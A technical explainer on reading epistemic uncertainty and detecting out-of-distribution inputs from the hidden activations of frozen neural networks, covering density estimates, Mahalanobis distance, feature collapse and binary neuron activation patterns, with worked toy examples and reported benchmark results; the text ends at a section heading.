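# Reading epistemic uncertainty from the hidden activations of pretrained networks

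## Hidden activations and what a network does not know

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. The user sees the label and perhaps a percentage, but the network also computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. These often look unusual when the input resembles nothing in the training data. For about a decade, researchers have tried to use this difference to measure uncertainty, that is, to estimate how far to trust an already trained network's answer.

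### Layers, neurons and channels

In a plain network each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, adds an offset to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing $g^{(0)}(x)=x$ for the input, layer $k$ computes

$$f^{(k)}(x) = W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)}(x) + b^{(k)}, \qquad g^{(k)}(x) = \max\bigl(0, f^{(k)}(x)\bigr).$$

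Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each entry of $g^{(k)}(x)$ is one neuron's activation, the number it outputs for the input $x$. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights slides over the image and produces a number at every position. The resulting grid is called a channel, and its average or maximum serves as the channel's single activation. An activation pattern describes which neurons respond to an input and how strongly.

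The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the total of the exponentiated logits, giving probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence.

A pretrained network is frozen if its weights stay fixed after training, and a method that works on it without retraining is post-hoc. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) gave an early example of a post-hoc method in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They rescaled a trained classifier's logits and slightly changed the pixels of each input, which made unfamiliar images easier to detect. They examined only the softmax output, not the hidden layers.

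### How a classifier can be confident about an airplane

A toy classifier for cats and dogs has three neurons in its last hidden layer: one responds to pointed ears, one to slit pupils and one to a long snout. (Neurons in real networks seldom have such clear meanings.) The logit for "cat" is 3 × (ears + pupils), and the logit for "dog" is 6 × snout. No activation exceeded 1 on the training photographs. A typical cat photograph gives activations of 0.8 for ears, 0.7 for pupils and 0.1 for snout. The logits are then 4.5 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", which softmax converts to a 98% probability of "cat".

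The next input is a photograph of an airplane. The swept wings activate the ear neuron at 2.5, while the pupil neuron stays at 0 and the snout neuron is at 0.1. The logits are 7.5 and 0.6, and the confidence in "cat" is 99.9%, higher than for the actual cat. Softmax only compares the classes with each other and has no term for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two animals and the same airplane to argue that training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its own classes from everything else.

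*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the theorem behind the toy example for ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor, so the confidence tends to 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

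Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have limits, but they also measured confidence on images directly. They scaled up random noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced the scaled noise back into the legal range of pixel values, each network still gave more than 98% of these images a confidence above 95%. Smoothed noise without the scaling was a milder test. Average confidence on it was 46% for the digit network and 83% for the CIFAR-10 network, which averaged 95% on its own test images. Confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliar inputs, but not enough to rely on.

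In the toy example, the ear neuron, one step before the output, had an activation of 2.5. No training image had produced that value, so it could have served as a warning, but softmax turned it into extra confidence.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and one formula

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show either of two animals, it stays ambiguous however many other photographs the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the features available. For example, if the classifier could also use images from a sharper camera,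 the uncertainty caused by the blur would become epistemic, because the extra images could reduce it.

The standard way to put numbers on the two needs a set of plausible models, all of which fit the training data. The usual set is an ensemble: the same design trained several times from different random starting weights. Let model $m$ of $M$ give the class probabilities $p_m$, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: 0 bits when one class has everything, 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Then

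$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{I(y;\text{model})}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The middle term is the mutual information between the prediction and the model, which measures how much we would learn about the label if we knew which model was right. In practice, we compute the other two terms and subtract.

Suppose two models both give 50% cat and 50% dog. The average prediction and each model's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. The predictions agree, and both indicate that the image is ambiguous. Suppose instead that one model gives 99% cat and the other 99% dog. The average is again 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are the mutual information, which measures the models' disagreement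 and is counted as epistemic uncertainty.

The identity is elementary information theory, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, but it is still an open question whether its terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg report one known weakness, which appears when the models disagree but none of them is confident. For example, if one model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three classes and the other assigns 20%, 30% and 50%, they favor different classes. Yet the mutual information is only about 0.1 bits, so nearly all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

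Mutual information cannot measure the epistemic uncertainty of a single frozen network. With $M=1$, the average prediction is the network's own prediction, so the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero for every input, including airplanes. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to any predictor that commits to one distribution, because such a predictor "pretends to have precise knowledge". The entropy of the single network is not a good substitute either. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares 30 networks of the same design, all trained on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Their softmax entropies varied considerably, so the entropy for an unfamiliar image depends partly on which training run produced the network.

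Hidden activations are of practical interest because an ensemble takes more compute with every member, and few people can afford to train a large pretrained model even twice. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum et al., 2020) proposes equating epistemic uncertainty with how improbable a hidden layer's activations are, given those that the training data produced. This needs only one network and one pass through it. But the calculation involves no set of models, so the score is a stand-in for the mutual information in the formula, and whether it tracks epistemic uncertainty at all is disputed. A layer can also discard information about the input but cannot add any, and when a familiar and an unfamiliar input end up with nearly the same activations (feature collapse), no score computed from that layer will separate them.

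### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means determining whether an input came from the distribution that produced the training data, while failure prediction means determining whether the network's answer will be wrong. The two are easy to confuse because the airplane is both an OOD input and one the network gets wrong.

A line drawing of a cat is out-of-distribution for the toy classifier, which trained only on photographs, but the label "cat" is still correct if the ears and pupils activate the right neurons. In that case, an OOD detector should flag the drawing, but a failure predictor should not. An input can also be in-distribution and misclassified, such as a sharp-eared terrier from the same collection as the training photographs that the network labels "cat".

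Postels and colleagues object that much earlier work tested epistemic uncertainty by OOD detection alone. They argue that whether an input is out-of-distribution does not depend on the model, while epistemic uncertainty should follow how well the model generalises, and so should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the model performs worse. Benchmarks differ on this point. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks (the drawing), and semantic shift is the arrival of a new class (the airplane). According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), new-class detection treats every covariate-shifted image as in-distribution, whereas failure detection treats only the correctly classified ones that way. Some authors want models to handle all covariate shift and detectors to flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a model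 should reject the input when covariate shift leaves the question without a sensible answer. A drawing too crude to be recognised as either animal would be an example.

Even true epistemic uncertainty, computed from a set of models, would not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues imagine unlimited training data on cats and dogs. Only one plausible model would remain and epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero, but an airplane would still be OOD. They tested the idea on a small scale by fitting an approximate distribution over the weights of a last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse. In a research note, Andreas (2021) raises a related doubt about ensembles that have learned to handle OOD inputs well. If every member assigns equal probability to each class when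 shown an airplane, total entropy is at its maximum and disagreement is zero, so the formula treats the uncertainty as purely aleatoric.

With finite data, disagreement between models is still useful. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary single network was highly competitive in selective prediction, where the model may decline some inputs and only the rest count towards its accuracy. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting very unfamiliar images. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since Hofman and colleagues used total uncertainty for the first task and epistemic uncertainty for the second. Even so, a method's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on the other.

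### Where in the network a signal can sit

The simplest signals consider each activation separately. For example, comparing the ear neuron's value of 2.5 with the range seen in training shows that the airplane is unusual.

Correlations within a layer can reveal inputs whose individual activations all look normal. A second airplane, farther from the camera, gives activations of 1.0 for ears, 0 for pupils and 0 for snout. Each value lies inside its training range, and the confidence in "cat" is 95%. But in the training photographs that the classifier labels "cat", ears and pupils are active together. The product of these two activations is 0.56 for the typical cat and 0 for this airplane. Some density estimates already use part of this information. For example, the Mahalanobis distance rescales the distance from an average by the variances and correlations of the features.

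Correlations between layers compare activations at different depths. Suppose the line drawing produces exactly the same three numbers in the last hidden layer as the cat photograph, so nothing computed from that layer can distinguish them. An earlier layer has a channel that responds to fur texture. In cat photographs this channel is active whenever the ear neuron is, but for the drawing it stays at zero. This break in the usual relation shows that the drawing is unfamiliar, even though the network labels it correctly. A signal can therefore be very good at detecting OOD inputs yet raise a false alarm about failure each time it detects one.

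### Scoring a detector

OOD inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, as a fox would for the cat-and-dog classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as the airplane, hardly resemble it at all. Hofman and colleagues use ImageNet as the familiar data, the SSB-hard and NINCO collections as near-OOD, and photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist) and of surface textures (Textures) as far-OOD.

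Two measures recur throughout the literature. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher score than a random in-distribution one, where a high score means "unfamiliar"; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and then reports the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as well. Lower is better. (The letters stand for false positive rate, because the convention counts "in-distribution" as the positive answer.)

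Suppose 20 in-distribution images have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four OOD images have the scores 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Pairing each OOD image with each in-distribution image gives 80 pairs. The OOD images outscore 10, 18, 20 and 20 of the in-distribution images, for a total of 68 pairs, so the AUROC is 68/80, or 0.85. If we accept every image that scores 19 or less, we accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, or 95%. We also accept the OOD images at 10.5 and 18.5, which are two of the four, so the FPR95 is 50%.

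A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. When Hein and colleagues used softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 from the house numbers of SVHN, the AUROC was also 0.85, but the FPR95 was 78%, so the detector missed most of the OOD images at that threshold. FPR95 can also change a lot when AUROC is already high. On one pairing of datasets, Liang and colleagues raised the AUROC only from 0.953 to 0.991, while the FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. They had tuned their settings on 1,000 images from the OOD set they were testing, which a deployed detector could not do.

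Li and colleagues put the average FPR95 of logit-based scores at over 60% across 14 ImageNet models. Results were worse on text, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had 96% accuracy on familiar data but an FPR95 above 90% on two other text collections. These figures depend on the pair of datasets as much as on the method. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) argues this for AUROC in particular, since near and far OOD inputs, new classes and altered images separate from the training data in different ways. A ranking of methods on one benchmark therefore partly reflects the kind of shift its designers chose.

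## Density estimates in hidden layers

When the toy classifier received the airplane, the ear neuron took a value that no training photograph had produced. A density estimate models how often the training data produce different activations, and gives a high score to an input whose activations were rare or absent in training. Postels and colleagues tried this on networks trained in the usual way, and checked whether the score follows the network's accuracy as well as the novelty of the input.

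### From a hidden vector to a score

Let $z$ be the list of activations that one layer produces for an input, and let $p(z)$ be the estimated probability density of $z$ under the training data. Postels and colleagues equate epistemic uncertainty with the surprise, $-\log p(z)$.

Their reasoning starts from the joint entropy of the input and the network's prediction $\hat y$, which splits into $H(x) + H(\hat y\,|\,x)$. They count the second term, the uncertainty about the prediction given the input, as aleatoric. The first term is the average of $-\log p(x)$, which measures how unexpected the input is. This term does not depend on the network, and it includes details that are irrelevant to the label, such as the color of the sofa behind a cat. Replacing $x$ with the hidden activations $z$ makes the term depend on the network, because $z$ contains only what the earlier layers kept. They propose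 this replacement without deriving it, so it needs to be tested.

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training data through the trained network, and record the chosen layer's activations together with the label that the network predicts.
2. If the layer is large, compress the activations by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. Postels and colleagues reduced each large layer of their image network to 512 numbers.
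3. For each predicted label $c$, fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped clouds with their own centers and spreads (five per label here). Also count how often the network predicts each label.
4. For a new input, compute $p(z) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(z\,|\,c)$ and take the negative logarithm.

Bayes' rule converts the same mixtures into a probability for each label given $z$. The entropy of those probabilities is an aleatoric score, which measures how ambiguous the input is.

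Suppose the layer has one neuron, whose activation is centered on 0 for cats and on 4 for dogs, with a variance of 1 for both, and that the labels are equally common. An input at 0 has a surprise of 1.6 (in natural logarithms) and is almost certainly a cat. At 2, halfway between the classes, the surprise is only 2.9, but the two labels are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. An input at 10, like the airplane, is very unlikely under either class but far less likely under cat than under dog, so its surprise is 19.6 while its entropy is practically zero.

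Regression networks predict a number, so there is no short list of labels to sum over. Postels and colleagues instead used a conditional normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. We can compute the density exactly from how much the network stretches the space at each point. They conditioned the flow on the prediction and integrated over a range of predictions. In a test on a wavy curve with a gap in the training data, surprise rose inside the gap, as did the uncertainty of an ensemble and of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

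### Mahalanobis distance and the correlations inside a density

For a single Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the surprise is half a squared distance plus a constant:

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2(z) + \text{constant}, \qquad d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Here $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix has each feature's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features everywhere else, so $d$ measures distance relative to how much the training data vary in each direction.

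Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the point $(1, 1)$, the squared distance is $(1 + 1 - 1.8)/0.19$, or about 1.05. For $(1, -1)$, it is $(1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19$, or 20. Each feature is one standard deviation from its mean at both points, so both would have a squared distance of 2 if we ignored the correlation. But the density at $(1, 1)$ is about 13,000 times higher, because the two features almost always rise and fall together. The distant airplane in the toy classifier, which activated the ear neuron but not the pupil neuron, resembles $(1, -1)$.

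A density with a full covariance matrix already uses correlations within a layer. A method built on such correlations would therefore have to beat a full-covariance density to show that it adds anything, and beating softmax confidence is not enough. The most direct test is to remove the correlations from a detector and measure its performance again.

Principal component analysis can discard this signal before the density is estimated. In the example, the training data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal through $(1, 1)$ and only 0.1 across it. If we keep just the first direction, $(1, -1)$ projects exactly onto the mean and looks typical. Compression drops the directions in which the training data vary least, and an unfamiliar input may well deviate in one of them. Postels and colleagues add that the method suits convolutional layers poorly because it ignores that a channel applies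 the same weights at every position.

Skipping the compression is also impractical. A full covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. With 40,000 training images and five clouds for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each cloud would have about 800 images for estimating those entries. The early layers of an image network have far more than 512 activations, so their matrices would be even larger.

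### What changes with depth

Which layer to use matters a great deal. A deterministic layer can map different inputs to the same activations, but it cannot map one input to different activations, so entropy can only fall or stay the same from layer to layer:

$$H(x) \ge H(z_0) \ge H(z_1) \ge \dots \ge H(z_{L-2}),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. For example, four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits, and a layer that merges them into two pairs leaves 1 bit. The supplement to the paper also claims this for differential entropy, the version for continuous quantities, but there it can fail: a layer that merely doubles ten activations adds ten bits. The inequality is safe if we treat activations as the finite set of values that a computer can store.

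Postels and colleagues infer that deeper layers should flag fewer inputs, since they retain fewer of the details that could make an input unusual. The inequality alone does not prove this, because it concerns the total information in familiar data and does not determine which unfamiliar inputs a layer merges with familiar ones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes this loss of detail in a deep ImageNet classifier. Structure in the density that was irrelevant to classification vanished within the first 34 layers. Two peaks had formed by layer 97, and at layer 142 they still held 97% of the images, with animals in one and artifacts in the other.

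Postels and colleagues tested the idea with a plain fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and with ResNet18, a convolutional network whose residual connections add a block's input to its output, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained each network five times and compared surprise with the mutual information of a ten-member ensemble and of Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout passes an input through one network several times with different neurons switched off at random.

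One experiment moved the test images away from the training data in small steps, rotating the digits by up to 180° in steps of 20° and adding increasingly strong noise to the house numbers. It measured accuracy at each step, along with the AUROC for telling the altered images from the originals. Surprise in shallow layers rose quickly after small changes. In deep layers it rose more slowly, much like the uncertainty of the ensemble and of dropout.

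This is probably because a shallow layer retains most of the information in the image, including details irrelevant to the label, so nearly any change to the image makes its activations unusual. A deep layer has discarded many of those details, so its activations become unusual only when a change affects the features used for classification. Such a change is also more likely to affect the network's prediction.

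They then tested the same scores on other datasets and on larger changes. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on | Earliest layer | Deepest layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.962 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
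| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added noise | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.757 | 0.824 |

The earliest layer often performs best, but it fails badly in some cases. It barely detected rotated house numbers, probably because early convolutional layers respond to edges and textures, which remain after rotation. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 0.042 means that a random house number was scored as less surprising than a random CIFAR-10 test photograph 96% of the time. Generative models, which estimate the density of the images themselves, are also known to fail on such pairs.

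The similarity between deep layers and ensembles also has limits. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble was almost perfect, while the deepest layer was not much better than chance. In ResNet18, that layer outputs the ten logits, so the density there describes the network's outputs more than its hidden features.

### A loss that keeps more of the input

If a layer discards too much, we can train it to keep more. Postels and colleagues attached a decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the input from the hidden vector, and trained both on

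$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = \mathcal L_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}(x, \hat x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image, MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rebuilding counts. After training they threw the decoder away. Detection improved as $\lambda$ grew, both for FashionMNIST on the digit network and for STL10, another set of photographs, on the house-number network. Even small weights helped, without noticeably reducing accuracy.

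The drawback appears close to the training data. Networks trained with different weights $\lambda$ on the extra loss lost accuracy at the same rate as the images became more distorted, but their surprise scores rose at very different rates. The scores resembled those of dropout without the extra loss and those of the ensemble with a large weight. Accuracy therefore can't guide the choice of $\lambda$, and choosing the weight that best detects unfamiliar datasets would tune the score for OOD detection instead of epistemic uncertainty. The extra loss also requires retraining, so it can't be used on a frozen network.

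### Surprise and wrong answers

The perturbation tests show that surprise and errors both increase as images get worse, but not whether surprise can pick out the individual images that the network gets wrong. Postels and a largely different team tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021). They corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images in 15 ways at five levels of severity and measured the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. Surprise with the reconstruction loss scored 0.79, about the same as softmax entropy at 0.78, while an ensemble scored 0.85 and dropout 0.87. On CIFAR-100, surprise fell to 0.73, below softmax entropy at 0.76.

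Postels, Segu and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated driving task in which the network labels every pixel as night falls or rain gets heavier. Surprise scored 0.74 and softmax entropy 0.85. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a density method that preserves information in a different way, scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In the image classification experiments, however, the density methods were competitive at OOD detection. The researchers suggest that features contain a lot of information unrelated to whether the answer is right, and they advise against relying on feature density alone when a score has to track errors.

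All the density methods in that study changed how the network trained. But the 2020 paper includes a test on an unmodified pretrained network that labels the pixels of street scenes, and the result is similar. Surprise separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.92 for the label entropy computed from the same kind of density and 0.94 for ordinary softmax entropy. The order was partly reversed for finding unfamiliar objects on the road. At the threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, surprise also flagged 24% of the ordinary ones, compared with 38% for dropout and 45% for softmax entropy. However, dropout was better among the highest-scoring pixels, with an average precision of 9.8% against 3.1% for surprise. Surprise also had some advantage because Postels and colleagues chose the settings of its mixtures on a validation set that contained anomalous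 objects.

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, tested a pretrained classifier on ImageNet. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from each image to the center of its predicted class in the last hidden layer. This distance predicted errors on ordinary test images less well than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.84. It was slightly better at detecting 30,000 images from classes absent from the network's training data, at 0.84 against 0.82. They suspected that many misclassified images lie close to the training data, in regions where the network does not separate the classes well. They also trained a small network on both the softmax confidence and an image's nearest neighbors in the hidden layer, and it outperformed either score on both tasks.

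Researchers disagree about which type of uncertainty such a distance measures. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean of frozen features as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that blur, noise and occlusion push features away from those of clean images. A blurred photograph and a photograph of an object missing from the training data can both have low feature density, so we can't tell from the score alone whether more training data would help.

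The most developed argument for the epistemic reading comes from Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*. They work with vision-language models, which map images and captions into one shared space of vectors called embeddings. They define epistemic uncertainty as how much an input's embedding varies across all the weight settings that the training data leave plausible, and connect it to density in three steps:

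- If the embedding responds roughly linearly to small changes in the weights, its variance is large when it is sensitive to those changes.
- Training tends to make this sensitivity low where data are plentiful and leaves it unconstrained elsewhere. Ju and colleagues note that the mathematics guarantees only an average condition, not low sensitivity at each point.
- Inputs that are rare in the training data end up in sparse regions of the embedding space. This is an assumption, with some empirical support.

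If all three steps hold, low density implies high uncertainty. The last step is the weakest here, because feature collapse would put an unfamiliar input in a dense region.

Ju and colleagues replaced the Gaussian mixture with a flow that works directly on the surface of the sphere where these embeddings lie. They fitted it to a million public image-caption pairs and used it to decide which ImageNet images a frozen model should classify. When they kept only the 10% of images with the lowest surprise, accuracy was 73% with the flow and 66% with a Gaussian mixture, while dropout reached 71% with about nine times the computation. A poor density estimate can be worse than none, as on a set of sketches that the mixture ranked almost exactly backwards, so that removing more high-surprise images lowered accuracy on the rest.

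Ju and colleagues also report a near-perfect correlation between uncertainty and error. This is a rank correlation between the share of images removed and the accuracy on the rest, so a perfect value means only that accuracy kept rising as images were removed, however slowly. On the sketches, the length of the embedding before scaling did slightly better than the flow, and it requires no density model.

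### Feature collapse and layers that have not collapsed

Better density estimation cannot undo feature collapse. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The network can classify perfectly while discarding the second coordinate. An input whose second coordinate is a thousand times larger than anything in the training data then gets the same features, and so the same density estimate, as an ordinary input with the same first coordinate.

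A common remedy is to require that distances in feature space roughly follow distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1, x_2),$$

where $h$ is the network up to the chosen layer and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound (sensitivity) prevents collapse, and the upper bound (smoothness) stops trivial changes from causing large jumps. As Hofman and colleagues explain, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty enforces this approximately with residual connections and spectral normalization, a training technique that limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It then fits one Gaussian per class. But spectral normalization means retraining, and it relies on an architecture with residual connections.

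In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) leave the network unchanged and look for an earlier layer that has not collapsed. They trained small networks on the two-coordinate problem and changed only the second coordinate of an input. With a loose limit on stretching, the last hidden layer no longer distinguished the altered input from the original, but an earlier layer did.

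To find such a layer in a large network, they borrow two measures from research on neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to bunch around their class averages late in training. The first is the variance within classes as a fraction of the total variance, summed over all features. They treat a layer as collapsed if this fraction is below 0.2. The second is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class average. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one with the highest accuracy.

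For instance, suppose one feature has a variance of 1 within each of two classes, whose averages are −1 and 1. The total variance is 2 and the ratio is 0.5, so the layer passes. If a later layer moves the averages to −3 and 3 without changing the spread, the total is 10 and the ratio is 0.1, so that layer fails even though no two inputs have merged. The ratio is only a proxy for feature collapse, and because it is computed only from familiar classes, it cannot directly show whether the layer would map an unfamiliar input among them.

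The chosen layer is usually too large for a density model, so Jimenez and Katzfuss compress it with a variant of principal component analysis that reduces channels and image positions separately. They ignore correlations between channels when fitting the compression, because the full covariance matrix for one ResNet50 layer would be 131,072 by 131,072. They then fit a Gaussian per class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a new linear classifier with a distribution over its weights to make predictions. They call the combination a probabilistic skip connection.

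One test of the density used networks trained on clean and deliberately ambiguous digits, with FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data. ResNet18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with the ordinary last layer, and neither spectral normalization nor the skip connection changed it. For VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, the skip connection raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. This supports the claim that an ordinary network can still contain a usable layer after its last one has lost information. However, clothing is an easy far-OOD test for a digit network, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data.

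On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the skip connection improved calibration by reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 percentage points to 0.5. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Spectral normalization left the gap at 2.2 points. The skip connection's predictions come from a new classifier, so the improvement may not be due to the choice of layer alone.

### Density in a driving system

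*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) extends per-class densities from small images to full driving scenes. It uses them for 3D occupancy prediction, in which a network takes images from six cameras around a car, divides the surrounding space into half-meter cubes, and predicts whether something is in each cube and what it is. *OCCUQ* adapts Deep Deterministic Uncertainty instead of the skip connections. It replaces the part of the network that makes the final predictions and trains it with spectral normalization, so the method is not purely post-hoc. It then fits one Gaussian for each of the 17 classes to the 32 features of each cube.

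Heidrich and colleagues used scenes with fog, snow, motion blur, missing cameras and similar faults as unfamiliar data, and averaged the surprise over all the cubes in a scene. The density method had a mean AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a five-member ensemble and 0.54 for the entropy of the original network. It took 0.45 seconds per prediction, against 0.42 for the original network and 2.11 for the ensemble, which also needed five times the memory. The comparison somewhat favors density because they scored the ensemble by its total entropy rather than the disagreement between its members.

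Removing the residual connections from the new part of the network lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67. Cube size also affected the AUROC, which was 0.58 on the coarsest of the network's four grids, perhaps because a large cube often contains several things.

Heidrich and colleagues also used surprise to adjust the network's confidence, making its probabilities less extreme in scenes with high surprise. On the corrupted scenes, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5 to 1.7 percentage points, matching the ensemble's gap after the same adjustment. Surprise was much less useful for finding the source of a problem. When they corrupted only the front camera and used surprise to locate the affected region, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the ensemble.

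## On-off patterns of neurons

A density estimate uses the exact value of every activation, and fitting one to a layer with hundreds of neurons takes a lot of data. Keeping only one bit per neuron is simpler. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero, so a layer of six neurons turns each input into a binary string such as 101100. Olber, Radlak and colleagues flag an image as unfamiliar when its strings differ too much from those of the training images (*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, 2022).

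### From a binary string to a score

The method works on a frozen network. For a fully connected layer it has four steps:

1. Run each training image through the network and record the layer's string.
2. Store the strings in separate sets, one per label.
3. For a new image, record the string and the label that the network predicts.
4. Find the nearest stored string for that label, using the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two strings differ.

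Suppose a new image has the string 101100 and the network labels it "cat". If the stored cat strings are 101000 and 001110, the first differs in one position and the second in two, so the score is the smaller distance, 1. An identical string stored under "dog" would not change the score, because the search covers only strings with the predicted label. This restriction comes from the conference slides, whereas the formula in the paper takes the nearest string from the whole training set.

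A convolutional layer has a neuron for every channel and position, so its full string would be extremely long. Olber and colleagues therefore reduce each channel to one number, either its average or its maximum. They then set the smallest *p* percent of these numbers to 0 and the remaining positive ones to 1. With 512 channels and *p* = 90, about 51 channels are on. The string shows which channels respond most strongly, so it stays the same if we multiply every activation in the layer by ten.

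Each layer needs its own *p*, type of pooling and distance threshold. Olber and colleagues choose them by trying many settings on a validation set that includes unfamiliar images, and then keep the layers with the highest validation accuracy. They combine these layers in one of two ways. The first adds up the differences between each layer's distance $d_l$ and its threshold $\tau_l$, after scaling both:

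$$\text{score} = \sum_{l} (d_l - \tau_l).$$

The second is a majority vote. Suppose three layers have scaled distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and thresholds of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. The distances minus their thresholds add up to 0.05, which is above the combined threshold of zero. But only the second layer exceeds its own threshold, so a majority vote accepts the image.

### What one bit per neuron keeps

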